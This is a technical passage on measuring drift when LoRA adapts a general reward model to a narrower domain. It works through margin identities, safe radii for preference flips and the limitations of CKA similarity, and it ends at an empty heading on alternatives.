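# Measuring drift in LoRA-adapted reward models through hidden representations, probes and adapter weights

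## Reward models, LoRA and three kinds of drift

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, instead of text. The reward should be higher for responses that people would prefer. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common uses. A developer can generate many responses to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, or use the reward as the training signal for another language model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both cases, another system relies on the reward model's scores, so errors in those scores affect that system too.

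Developers often want a reward model that judges well in one field, such as medicine or code. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this with relatively little compute by keeping the model's existing weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The addition may also unintentionally change the model's judgments on ordinary material. Developers can check for this by comparing the model's judgments, or its weights and internal activity, before and after training.

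### From a preference pair to a reward

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Human annotators usually choose the preferred response, but sometimes another language model does.

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden state. Ordinarily an output layer turns the last layer's hidden states into predictions of the next token. A reward model has a reward head there instead, usually a single linear layer. *CRISP* (2026) gives the usual formula:

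$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ is the final-layer hidden state at the last non-padding token, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the head's weights and bias. In these models, a hidden state can draw only on the tokens up to its position, so the last token is the first position whose state can reflect the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at every earlier token.

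Nobody tells the model what number a response deserves. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise comparisons, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and describes it as the default for reward modelling in RLHF. The probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ is $\sigma(m)$, where $m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$ is the margin and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The loss for the pair is

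$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

Huo and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scores a short, correct answer 1.23 and a long, wrong one −0.92. The margin is 2.15, so the predicted probability that the short answer is preferred is about 0.90, and the loss is about 0.11. If the annotator had preferred the long answer, the margin would be −2.15 and the loss about 2.26, and training would push the two scores together and then reverse their order. Equal scores give a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693.

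Adding 10 to both rewards changes none of this, because the loss depends only on their difference. Training therefore does not determine where zero lies on the reward scale, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and a reward of 1.23 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. For that reason, it recommends judging a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on held-out data, its calibration and its downstream effects rather than by its raw scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs with a positive margin, and guessing gets 50%. It ignores the size of the margin, so a margin of 0.02 counts as much as one of 2.15.

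### What LoRA changes

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a practical problem: retraining every weight of a large model for every task produces a full-sized copy each time. They guessed that the change a task requires is much simpler than the weight matrix it applies to. So they froze each chosen matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and learned only a product of two thin matrices:

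$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The term $(\alpha/r)BA$ is the adapter update. Whatever the input, the rank $r$ limits the update to shifting the layer's output within a space of at most $r$ dimensions. The rank also sets the number of trainable weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=16$, LoRA trains 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would train.

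LoRA multiplies $BA$ by alpha divided by $r$. With $r=16$, an alpha of 16 leaves $BA$ unchanged and an alpha of 32 doubles it. A low rank therefore does not guarantee a small change, because an update confined to a few directions can still be large in them. Hu and colleagues found that, with the Adam optimiser, tuning alpha has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate, so they kept alpha fixed. PEFT, a widely used library for this kind of training, also offers a variant that divides alpha by $\sqrt{r}$, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation. With alpha at 16 and rank at 64, the original rule multiplies $BA$ by 0.25 and the variant multiplies it by 2.

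Anyone measuring drift can attribute a departure from $W_0$ to training, because $B$ starts at zero and the adapter has no effect until it is trained. $W_0$ also stays intact, so a developer can switch the adapter off and run the starting model from the same files. Hugging Face warns that if the bias terms are trained as well, the model with its adapter off no longer matches the original. The storage savings also explain why people make so many adapters. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB with LoRA, against 35 TB for 100 full copies.

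Developers normally train the reward head in full instead of using LoRA. When a user asks PEFT to adapt all linear layers, the library leaves out the output layer. PEFT's maintainers, in a code change shown on SemanticDiff's *FIX* page, call full fine-tuning of the head "the generally desired behavior". According to Mintlify's *reward trainer* page, which documents TRL, a library for training on preferences, anyone who starts from an ordinary language model must list the head among the modules to train and save. Full training makes sense because a new head begins with random weights, and LoRA would save nothing, since a linear head with one output is a single row of numbers, which already has rank one. A reward model "trained with LoRA" has therefore usually changed in both the adapted layers and the head, so measuring only the adapter update misses the change in the head.

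### Two starting models

Papers on reward models use "base model" for two quite different things, and the difference decides whether there was anything to forget.

In one case, called conversion here, training turns a language model with no trained reward head into a reward model. This is the common approach. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general chat model, and adds a layer that turns the end-of-response hidden state into a reward. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does the same with smaller chat models, using LoRA at rank 16.

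In the other case, specialisation, a developer starts with a general reward model and trains it further on pairs from a narrower field. One strong candidate, an 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), averages 88.6 across seven reward-model benchmarks. Adding a medical adapter to a model like that could seriously harm judgments that were already good.

Only specialisation puts earlier scalar preferences at risk, because before conversion the model assigns no rewards and so has no margin whose sign could change. A chat model does assign different probabilities to different responses, which one could read as preferences of a kind, but these are not rewards and the new head doesn't inherit them. Conversion experiments can measure how well preferences learned on one dataset transfer to another. Le and colleagues trained a Qwen model on one helpfulness dataset, using labels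 from a weaker reward model. The Qwen model was 0.33 points more accurate than the weaker model on that dataset and 2.61 points less accurate on another. This was a failure to transfer rather than forgetting, because the Qwen model had never learned the second dataset's preferences.

Whatever the language model already represents does carry over in conversion. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models built on successive training stages of the same chat model and finds that particular capabilities from each stage seem to reappear in the reward model. For instance, reward models built on the later stages had lower safety scores but higher scores on most other measures. This kind of loss comes from the choice of starting model, and comparing reward preferences before and after training would not reveal it.

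The two cases are easy to confuse in medicine. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 777 medical pairs that biomedical experts had checked. Four general models scored between 75.1% and 78.5%, and the paper's own medical model scored 80.5%, which is a fair argument for medical reward models. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a general test, the medical model scored 86.6%, while FsfairX, a general model also built on Llama-3, scored 90.6%. The medical model was trained from Llama-3, not from FsfairX, with general preference pairs mixed into its training data, so this gap can't be forgetting. Measuring forgetting would have required starting from a general reward model and testing that same model before and after medical training.

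Clear cases of further training on an existing reward model are rarer, and many are outside text. *FLoRA* (2025) uses low-rank updates to fit a robot's existing reward function to new human preferences. It aims to address catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a reward model for generated images to pictures from a newer image generator. To prevent the damage that plain fine-tuning was expected to do to the older preferences, it compares the new training gradient at each step with one computed on old pairs and removes the component that conflicts with the old gradient. It trains the full model rather than a LoRA adapter. For text, *AdaJudge* (2026) describes URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which adds a new head to an existing Skywork reward model to score several attributes of a response. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey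 of reward models, still lists continual learning from rewards as an open direction, with forgetting among the obstacles.

### Three kinds of drift

"Drift" can refer to a change in any of three things: the weights, the hidden states or the judgments.

Weight drift is the change in the model's parameters. For a matrix with a LoRA adapter, it is exactly $(\alpha/r)BA$, and for a frozen matrix without one, it is zero. The change in the reward head has to be recorded separately. Developers can measure the size and direction of the adapter update without running the model on any text.

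Representation drift is the change in hidden states on fixed comparison inputs, the same prompts and responses fed to both models. Each layer has its own drift. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two sets of hidden states arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1 (most similar). A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to frozen hidden states, tests whether they still contain a particular piece of information.

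Preference drift is a change in which response the model prefers. If training moved the two rewards for the mitochondria pair from 1.23 and −0.92 to 5.23 and 3.08, both would rise by 4 and the preference would stay the same. If it moved them to 0.10 and 0.40, the adapted model would prefer the wrong answer. The pair would then be a flip, which is a pair on which the adapted model and the starting reward model prefer different responses.

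Some flips correct a mistake, whereas forgetting means only a loss of performance that the starting model had. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) measures forgetting separately from learning. Its experiments use a language model trained on school mathematics, but the same distinction applies to reward models. It measures learning by accuracy on the new task and forgetting by average accuracy on three older ones. Plain LoRA and a version that penalizes the size of the update both reached 24.8% on the new task, but they averaged 60.9% and 63.3% respectively on the older tasks. Accuracy in the new domain therefore doesn't show how much a model has forgotten in the old ones. Accuracy in the old domains can also hide flips. If a reward model judges 90 of 100 general pairs correctly both before and after adaptation, it may have flipped none of them or as many as 20.

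Zero drift is not the goal either. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) turned a small chat model, gemma-2B-it, into a reward model in two ways. Training only a new head on the frozen language model gave 63.8% accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source. Training the language model as well raised this to 72.1% and also improved accuracy on both outside test sets. They also warn that a randomly initialised head can distort useful features during training. Hidden states therefore have to change for the model to learn preferences well, but some of the change may be harmful, and a drift score combines the two.

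Internal checks are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Good labels are slow and expensive to collect, as the expert review behind those 777 medical pairs suggests. The other common test, training a language model against the reward model and evaluating the result, takes a lot of computing, as Huo and colleagues note. Comparing hidden states takes one pass through each model over unlabelled text, and comparing adapter weights takes no text. Probes, however, need labelled examples to learn from. Internal checks also work layer by layer, so, unlike the final reward, they can show where in the network a change begins.

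Counting flips doesn't need labels either, which weakens the argument from labels. It needs only pairs of responses and both models' rewards, and the pass that produces the hidden states also produces the rewards. A developer needs labels only to tell whether a flip made things better or worse. Coverage is a stronger reason to look inside the model. Any set of test pairs is a tiny sample of what a general reward model might have to judge, but every judgment depends on the hidden states. If these have barely changed on a reasonable sample of text, the preferences may also be safe on pairs nobody has tried.

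Suppose a developer uses LoRA to specialise a general reward model to medicine and finds that its hidden states on everyday prompts look almost the same as before. The central question is how confident the developer should then be that the model still prefers the same responses on those prompts. The answer depends partly on geometry, because a small change in hidden states may or may not be able to reverse a margin, and partly on evidence from experiments that measured both internal change and preferences on the same models.

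## When a change in hidden states changes a preference

When the reward head is linear, we can calculate exactly how much a change in hidden states alters a preference. The same calculation shows that no single drift threshold, such as 5%, can be safe for every pair.

### The margin identity

Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the final hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in the starting reward model, taken at the token where the head computes the reward. Let $w$ be the head's weights. The bias adds the same amount to both rewards, so it drops out of the margin:

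$$m = w\cdot(h_c - h_r)$$

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write the Bradley-Terry loss in this form and treat a preference as a direction in the space of hidden states. The margin is positive when the difference between the two states points along $w$ and negative when it points against $w$.

After adaptation the head is $w'$ and the states are $h'_c = h_c + e_c$ and $h'_r = h_r + e_r$, so the new margin is $w'\cdot(h'_c - h'_r)$. Subtract the old margin, then add and subtract $w\cdot(h'_c - h'_r)$:

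$$m' - m = \underbrace{w\cdot(e_c - e_r)}_{\text{drift term}} + \underbrace{(w'-w)\cdot(h'_c - h'_r)}_{\text{head term}}$$

The drift term is the effect of moving the hidden states while keeping the old head. The head term is the effect of replacing the head once the states have moved. The two terms add up exactly to the change in the margin, and the preference between the pair flips if and only if that change moves the margin past zero.

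Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, proves the analogous identity for a language model that learns a series of tasks while its output layer stays frozen. The margin there is the difference between the scores of two candidate next tokens. Both scores come from the same hidden state, but each token has its own row of output weights, so the change in the margin is the dot product of the change in the state and the difference between the two rows. A reward model instead scores two hidden states with the same row. Wu also splits the change in a layer's output into an effect of new weights and an effect of new inputs, but multiplies the input change by the new weights, whereas the identity above uses the old ones. Both versions are exact and differ only in which effect includes the product of the two changes, so the share of the change attributed to the head is slightly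 arbitrary when both changes are large.

### Movement that leaves the margin alone

If the head is frozen, only the drift term remains. When training then moves both states by the same vector, $e_c - e_r$ is zero and the margin does not change, however far the states move. Both rewards may still rise or fall by the same amount, as when both mitochondria scores went up by 4.

Movement at right angles to $w$ also has no effect, because its dot product with $w$ is zero. *Task Adaptation Through Guidance in Frozen Feature Upsampling* (2026) uses this fact in a vision model. It computes the directions that the frozen classifier head maps to zero and restricts changes in the features to those directions, so the features can change while the head's outputs stay identical. A reward head has only one output, so in a model with 4,096-dimensional states, 4,095 independent directions have no influence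 on the reward.

That might suggest that nearly all drift is harmless. For drift in random directions this would be roughly right, since a random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. But reward training does not push at random. The gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the two final states are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_c} = -\sigma(-m)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_r} = \sigma(-m)\,w.$$

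Gradient descent therefore pushes the two states of every training pair in opposite directions along $w$, which changes the margin. The adapter's weights also affect pairs outside the training data, whose states could move either way along $w$. Drift from reward training is still unlikely to avoid $w$, the only direction that affects margins.

A frozen head does allow one guarantee. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the drift term can never exceed the length of $w$ times the length of $e_c - e_r$. So no flip can occur while

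$$\|w\|\,\|e_c - e_r\| < |m|.$$

The preference stays the same if the two states move relative to each other by less than the safe radius $|m|/\|w\|$, in any direction. Wu derives the same kind of radius for tokens, but must take the smallest one over the whole vocabulary, because any other token might overtake the leading one. A pair of responses has only one boundary, so no minimum is needed. If we know only how far each state moved, we can use $\|e_c\| + \|e_r\|$ in place of $\|e_c - e_r\|$, which is stricter but still valid. A pair that moves well beyond its safe radius may still keep the same preference.

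### An example with three coordinates

In a toy model with $w = (0,0,1)$, the reward is the third coordinate of the state. If $h_c = (10, 4, 0.6)$ and $h_r = (8, -3, 0.4)$, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, and the margin is 0.2. For this margin, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 55% probability that the chosen response is better.

Adding $(3,0,0)$ to both states moves the chosen state by 28% of its length and the rejected state by 35%, but the rewards stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The movement is harmless for two reasons, either of which would be enough. The head multiplies the first coordinate by zero, so adding $(3,0,0)$ to the chosen state alone would leave both rewards unchanged. The shift is also the same for both states, so it cannot change the margin. For example, adding $(0,0,5)$ to both would raise both rewards by 5 and leave the margin at 0.2.

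Suppose instead that the third coordinate of the chosen state falls by 0.15 and that of the rejected state rises by 0.15. The states move by 1.4% and 1.8% of their lengths, one twentieth of the previous movement. The rewards become 0.45 and 0.55, so the margin becomes −0.10 and the preference flips. The states moved 0.3 relative to each other, which exceeds the safe radius of 0.2. If each had moved by only 0.09, the preference could not have flipped, whatever the directions of movement.

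These numbers are invented, and the example exaggerates the problem because nearly all of each state's length is in coordinates that don't affect the reward. But the problem is general, because a percentage of total movement weights every direction equally, while the reward depends on only one.

### What a retrained head can do

Since developers normally train the head in full, the head term matters even if the hidden states have not moved at all.

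In the toy model, changing the head from $(0,0,1)$ to $(0,-0.05,1)$ flips the preference even if both hidden states stay the same. The change is 5% of the head's length. The difference between the two states is $(2, 7, 0.2)$, so the new margin is $-0.35 + 0.2 = -0.15$. Any comparison of hidden states would show no drift. Replacing the head $w$ with $-w$ would reverse every preference, also without changing the hidden states.

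This small change in the head was enough because the two states are about 7.3 units apart, even though their margin is small. *When Distance Distracts* shows that the size of the Bradley-Terry gradient for a pair also depends on the distance between its two representations, as well as on how wrong the prediction is. For a linear head, the gradient with respect to $w$ has length $\sigma(-m)\,\|h_c - h_r\|$, which is about 3.3 for the toy pair. A pair with the same margin but states only 0.5 apart would give about 0.23. Domain pairs with widely separated states therefore produce the largest updates to the head, and the margins of general pairs with widely separated states are the most vulnerable to those updates.

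Many of a real reward model's preferences can change while its hidden states stay the same. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edited only the head of eight existing reward models to stop them from preferring polished but flawed answers. For each type of flaw, they took pairs on which a model had preferred the flawed answer and averaged the difference between the two hidden states. They then subtracted a multiple of the head's component along the resulting directions. For RM-Mistral, the model in the mitochondria example, they subtracted 2.5 times that component, which reversed the head's response to those directions instead of just removing it. Accuracy on the chat pairs in the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, rose from 16.5% to 53.8%. The model's preference must therefore have flipped on at least 37% of those pairs, although every hidden state was the same as before.

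The edits also lowered some scores. The smallest model, a 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model, improved on RM-Bench overall but fell from 44.2% to 37.1% on code. Liu and colleagues set out to change preferences, so their results are evidence of what a head change can do, but ordinary domain training may have a much smaller effect.

Luo and colleagues found a similar range of preferences in fixed hidden states. They froze an existing 2-billion-parameter reward model and computed alternative heads from the main directions in which the states of chosen and rejected responses differed. On pairs testing humour, an ordinary trained head scored 69.0% and the best of 100 alternatives scored 96.4%. The higher score is inflated because that head was selected after the test, but the two heads must still disagree on at least 27% of the pairs.

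The head term can also cancel the drift term. Swapping the second and third coordinates of both toy states and of the head moves the states by 45% and 56% of their lengths. The drift term is then +6.8 and the head term is −6.8, so the margin is still 0.2. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies this effect in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Hidden representations in these networks can drift without changing the outputs, because later weights compensate. A linear decoder fitted to the original representation soon stops working.

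A developer can separate the two terms by saving the starting head and applying it to the adapted model's hidden states. The drift term is the resulting margin minus the original margin, and the head term is the rest of the change in margin. The two terms should be read together because large values can cancel, as +6.8 and −6.8 do.

### Why close pairs flip first

A relative shift of 0.3 in the rewards is enough to flip the toy pair but not the mitochondria pair, which has a margin of 2.15. For a given amount of drift, the number of flips therefore depends on how many pairs are close to a tie.

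The best measurements come from model compression, where engineers shrink a model and check which of its decisions change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models with the originals. For small changes, Felicio derives a flip rate of about half the average shift in margin times the density of margins at zero. The formula includes the half because only shifts towards the boundary can cause a flip, and about half the shifts in those models went that way. If the formula carries over to a reward model where 2% of general pairs have margins below 0.1, spread evenly, and adaptation shifts margins by 0.1 on average, about 1% of pairs should flip. A reward model with the same drift but twice as many near-ties would have twice as many flips.

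Individual decisions are also more likely to flip when their original margin is small. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compressed a small decision model by several methods and found that the original margin alone separated flipped from unflipped items with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.99. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped item had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one, and guessing gives 0.5. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that 84% of the flips in one converted image classifier were among the 10% of inputs with the smallest margins.

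Flips among near-ties are also the least certain to make the model worse. *CAMEL* (2026) found that a model that picks the better of two responses made mistakes more often when it gave the two verdicts similar probabilities. Scalar reward models probably behave the same way, in which case early flips would correct a fair number of errors while introducing others. This would help explain how compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) could change up to 13.6% of their answers with almost no difference in accuracy.

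These findings may not carry over fully to adapters, because rounding a model's weights acts somewhat like noise, whereas preference training pushes in a chosen direction. Suppose medical pairs teach a model to favour cautious answers. A general pair with a large margin could flip because one response is far more cautious than the other, while a near-tie between two equally cautious responses does not. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* found a similar limit. Its preregistered prediction that margins would locate the flips failed because it held only for conversions that preserved overall accuracy. Margins are a good guide to which pairs will flip after a mild change, but a poor one once the model has changed substantially.

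### Where the linear account stops

Some reward heads are not linear. The default head that Yang and colleagues used has a linear layer with 1,024 outputs, then a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then another linear layer. With such a head, a common shift may not cancel. For example, a one-dimensional head that outputs the state if it is positive and zero otherwise gives states of 0.5 and −1 rewards of 0.5 and 0. Subtracting 2 from both states makes both rewards zero and erases the preference. A frozen nonlinear head still has a safe radius if a constant $L$ limits how much the reward can change per unit of movement. The condition becomes $L(\|e_c\| + \|e_r\|) < |m|$, which is harder to meet because common movement now increases the left side.

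Other reward models have no single margin to track. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) produces a distribution of possible rewards for each response, and generative reward models generate a verdict as text. For these models, one would first have to define a preference, for instance as the response with the higher average score over many samples.

The account also doesn't cover conversion, because it starts without a trained $w$. The new head starts with random weights, usually drawn from a normal distribution (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*). These weights give a starting margin, but a different random seed would give a different margin, often with the opposite sign, so counting flips against it would be meaningless.

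The random head can still affect the hidden states. The loss pushes them along $w$, so early training pushes them in an arbitrary direction until the head has learned something. This fits a result from Yang and colleagues, who repeated their comparison of frozen and trained language models with only 8,000 pairs. The trained model scored higher than the frozen one on held-out pairs from the same source (66.1% against 62.2%), but lower on HHH-Alignment, an outside test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (65.1% against 68.8%). With 40,000 pairs, the trained model scored higher on both.

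## Comparing hidden representations with CKA

The margin calculation requires the reward head and covers only one pair at a time, at the final layer. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids these limits by comparing representations at any layer, without the head, and giving a single number for a whole set of inputs.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) brought CKA into the study of neural networks. Two networks trained from different random weights may hold much the same information in completely different coordinates, so comparing them coordinate by coordinate would miss the similarity. CKA instead measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two tables of similarities.

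### Computing the score for a reward model

The developer first chooses a fixed set of inputs for the comparison. Suppose these are 500 general preference pairs. They give 1,000 texts, each a prompt followed by one response. Both models must receive the same tokens, including any chat template, or differences in formatting will count as drift.

For every text, the developer records each layer's hidden state at the last non-padding token, where the head computes the reward. Some studies average over all tokens instead, as *PRISM* (2026) does for language models. That would be a poor choice here because two responses to the same prompt share the prompt's tokens and their hidden states, so averaging makes the responses look more alike than they are at the last token. Measured drift can also vary greatly with token position. In Wu's language-model experiment, one adapted model's states had moved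 by 97% at the last token of mathematics prompts, but by only 50% to 63% at four points in the answers.

For each layer, the states of the starting model form a matrix $X$ with one row per text and one column per hidden dimension, and those of the adapted model form $Y$. The developer subtracts each column's mean, so that every column averages zero, and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

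Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator also equals $\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two models' centred states for text $i$. It is large when texts with similar states in one model also have similar states in the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. If each model had only one hidden dimension, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two columns. Studies often report $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ for each layer as the amount of drift.

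The choice of texts can determine where drift appears. *PRISM* compared three models before and after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, using 200 prompts each from Wikipedia, general web text and school mathematics. In Granite-3.3, the CKA score fell furthest on mathematics, at the output layer, but in Llama-3.1 it fell furthest on web text.

A single score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) divides the drift on 300 harmful prompts by the drift on 300 harmless ones. A ratio above 1 at a layer means that fine-tuning changed the representations of the harmful prompts more. The developer of a medical reward model could compare drift on medical and general pairs in the same way, to see whether it is mostly confined to medicine.

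### Too few inputs inflate the score

Two unrelated sets of hidden states can have a CKA above 0.9 when computed on only a few hundred inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation of CKA for matrices of independent random numbers. When both matrices have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, it reduces to $d/(d+n+1)$. With 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.95 for 200 inputs, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000.

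The trouble comes from comparing each input with itself. In high-dimensional random data, an input's dot product with itself is far larger than with any other input. Both tables of similarities therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, and they match for that reason alone.

Real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is usually smaller than the formula suggests, but it doesn't go away. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. When they shuffled the scans so that scans and pictures no longer matched, the ordinary CKA score barely fell, while a debiased version dropped to about zero.

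To compute the debiased version, take the tables of dot products $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ and set their diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. Then calculate

$$S(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and tr is the sum of the diagonal. The extra terms take care of the centring. The debiased score is $S(K,L)/\sqrt{S(K,K)\,S(L,L)}$. It can be slightly negative, and a value near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains.

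Debiased CKA still has some bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The formula for $S$ is unbiased when every hidden dimension is available, as it is for a reward model, but CKA is a ratio of these estimates, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. They also study a related distance, $S(K,K)+S(L,L)-2S(K,L)$, which can be estimated without bias because it avoids the ratio. Unlike CKA, this distance changes when all the hidden states grow or shrink together.

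The bias can hide drift because it makes the models look more alike, so an ordinary CKA of 0.95 on 200 texts is weak evidence that little has changed. Shuffling the rows of one matrix and recomputing the score gives a rough idea of how much of the similarity is spurious.

### Two features, one of which sets the reward

The next problem remains even with more data. Suppose a layer has only two features, which have mean zero and are uncorrelated over the comparison inputs. The first feature's squared values sum to 100, and the second's sum to 1. The head gives the first feature a weight of zero and the second a weight of one, so the reward equals the second feature. For the starting model, $X^\top X$ is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1.

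Reversing the sign of the second feature for every input reverses every preference under the old head. CKA is still exactly 1, because the dot product between any two inputs contains the product of their second features, where the two sign changes cancel.

Deleting the second feature gives every response the same reward, so the model can no longer rank them. The numerator of CKA is $100^2=10{,}000$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{10{,}001}\times 100$, so the score is about 0.99995. Replacing the second feature with an unrelated one of the same size would reverse about half of the preferences and give a CKA of 0.9999.

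Shrinking the first feature tenfold leaves every reward exactly as it was. Both features now have a squared norm of 1, and the score is

$$\frac{10^2+1^2}{\sqrt{10{,}001}\times\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71.$$

A developer who relied on CKA would therefore reject the only harmless change of the four and accept the others.

CKA weights directions by how much the states vary along them, as Kornblith and colleagues show by rewriting the formula in terms of each model's principal directions. A direction's match with itself counts in proportion to the square of its variance. The second feature has 1% of the first one's variance and so only 0.01% of the first one's weight, which is why deleting it barely changes CKA.

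How badly this affects a real reward model depends on the share of the variance in its final hidden states that lies along the head's weights $w$. Reward training moves states along $w$, so the share could be well above 1%. It equals the variance of the rewards divided by the product of $\|w\|^2$ and the total variance of the final hidden states. If it is a fraction of a percent, final-layer CKA carries almost no information about preferences.

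The reflection would leave CKA at 1 even if the second feature had all the variance, because rotating or reflecting all the states together does not change CKA. Neither does scaling them all by the same positive factor or, because of the centring, adding the same vector to all of them. Invariance to scaling and to a common shift suits a reward model with a frozen linear head, because neither can change a preference. But rotation and reflection can reverse any preference unless the head changes to match.

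In their survey of these measures, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) state that a measure should be invariant to exactly those changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. They also explain why such measures are unsuitable for comparing outputs. Each output column has a fixed meaning, so a measure that ignores column order could treat two classifiers as identical even if they confidently chose different classes. A frozen reward head likewise gives one direction in the hidden states a fixed meaning.

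CKA's invariance to rotation makes sense for comparing networks trained from different random initializations. But an adapted reward model starts from the same weights as the model it is compared with, so their coordinates correspond, and a large rotation is a real change that would fully affect the old head. If the developer intends to fit a new head, rotation does no harm and the invariance is more appropriate.

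### Tests of whether CKA is reliable

The best-known evidence for CKA is a matching test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they used each similarity measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, then counted how often it was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method. The gap largely disappeared on transformers, the kind of network used in language and reward models, where every measure did reasonably well and one form of CCA was among the best.

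This is good evidence that CKA detects broad similarity between layers. But someone comparing a model with its adapted version already knows which layers correspond, and needs to know whether a difference affects the output.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether similarity measures respond to the deletion of important directions, are unaffected by unimportant differences between random starts, and track how well networks perform on unfamiliar data. CKA and CCA often did poorly. Orthogonal Procrustes, which measures the difference left after rotating one set of states onto the other as closely as possible, did consistently well. The paper suggests that CKA was only weakly linked to performance on unfamiliar data because it depends on products of squared feature sizes. This makes it less sensitive to moderate differences than Procrustes, which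 adds up squared differences.

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Murphy and colleagues summarise work by Davari and colleagues (2022), who showed that moving a subset of the inputs can change CKA a great deal, and that one can manipulate the score almost at will without changing what the network does. In the two-feature model with 100 inputs, we can add a third feature that the head ignores, equal to 10 for ten of the inputs and zero for the rest. If this feature is uncorrelated with the other two, CKA drops to 0.11, although every reward stays the same. A few unusual texts could lower CKA in a real model in the same way.

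Noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper limit on CKA, on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, for two representations that are identical except for strong, irrelevant noise in one of them. Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in the shared signal and $P$ is the number of inputs. For two dimensions and 200 inputs, the limit is about 0.1.

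CKA can miss a change in behavior or suggest one that didn't happen. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models behave differently and their final layers don't explain it, their hidden states must differ somewhere, but models with different hidden states may still behave identically. Even when the hidden states do differ, CKA may not detect it, because hidden states that differ by a reflection still have a CKA of 1.

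### The alternatives

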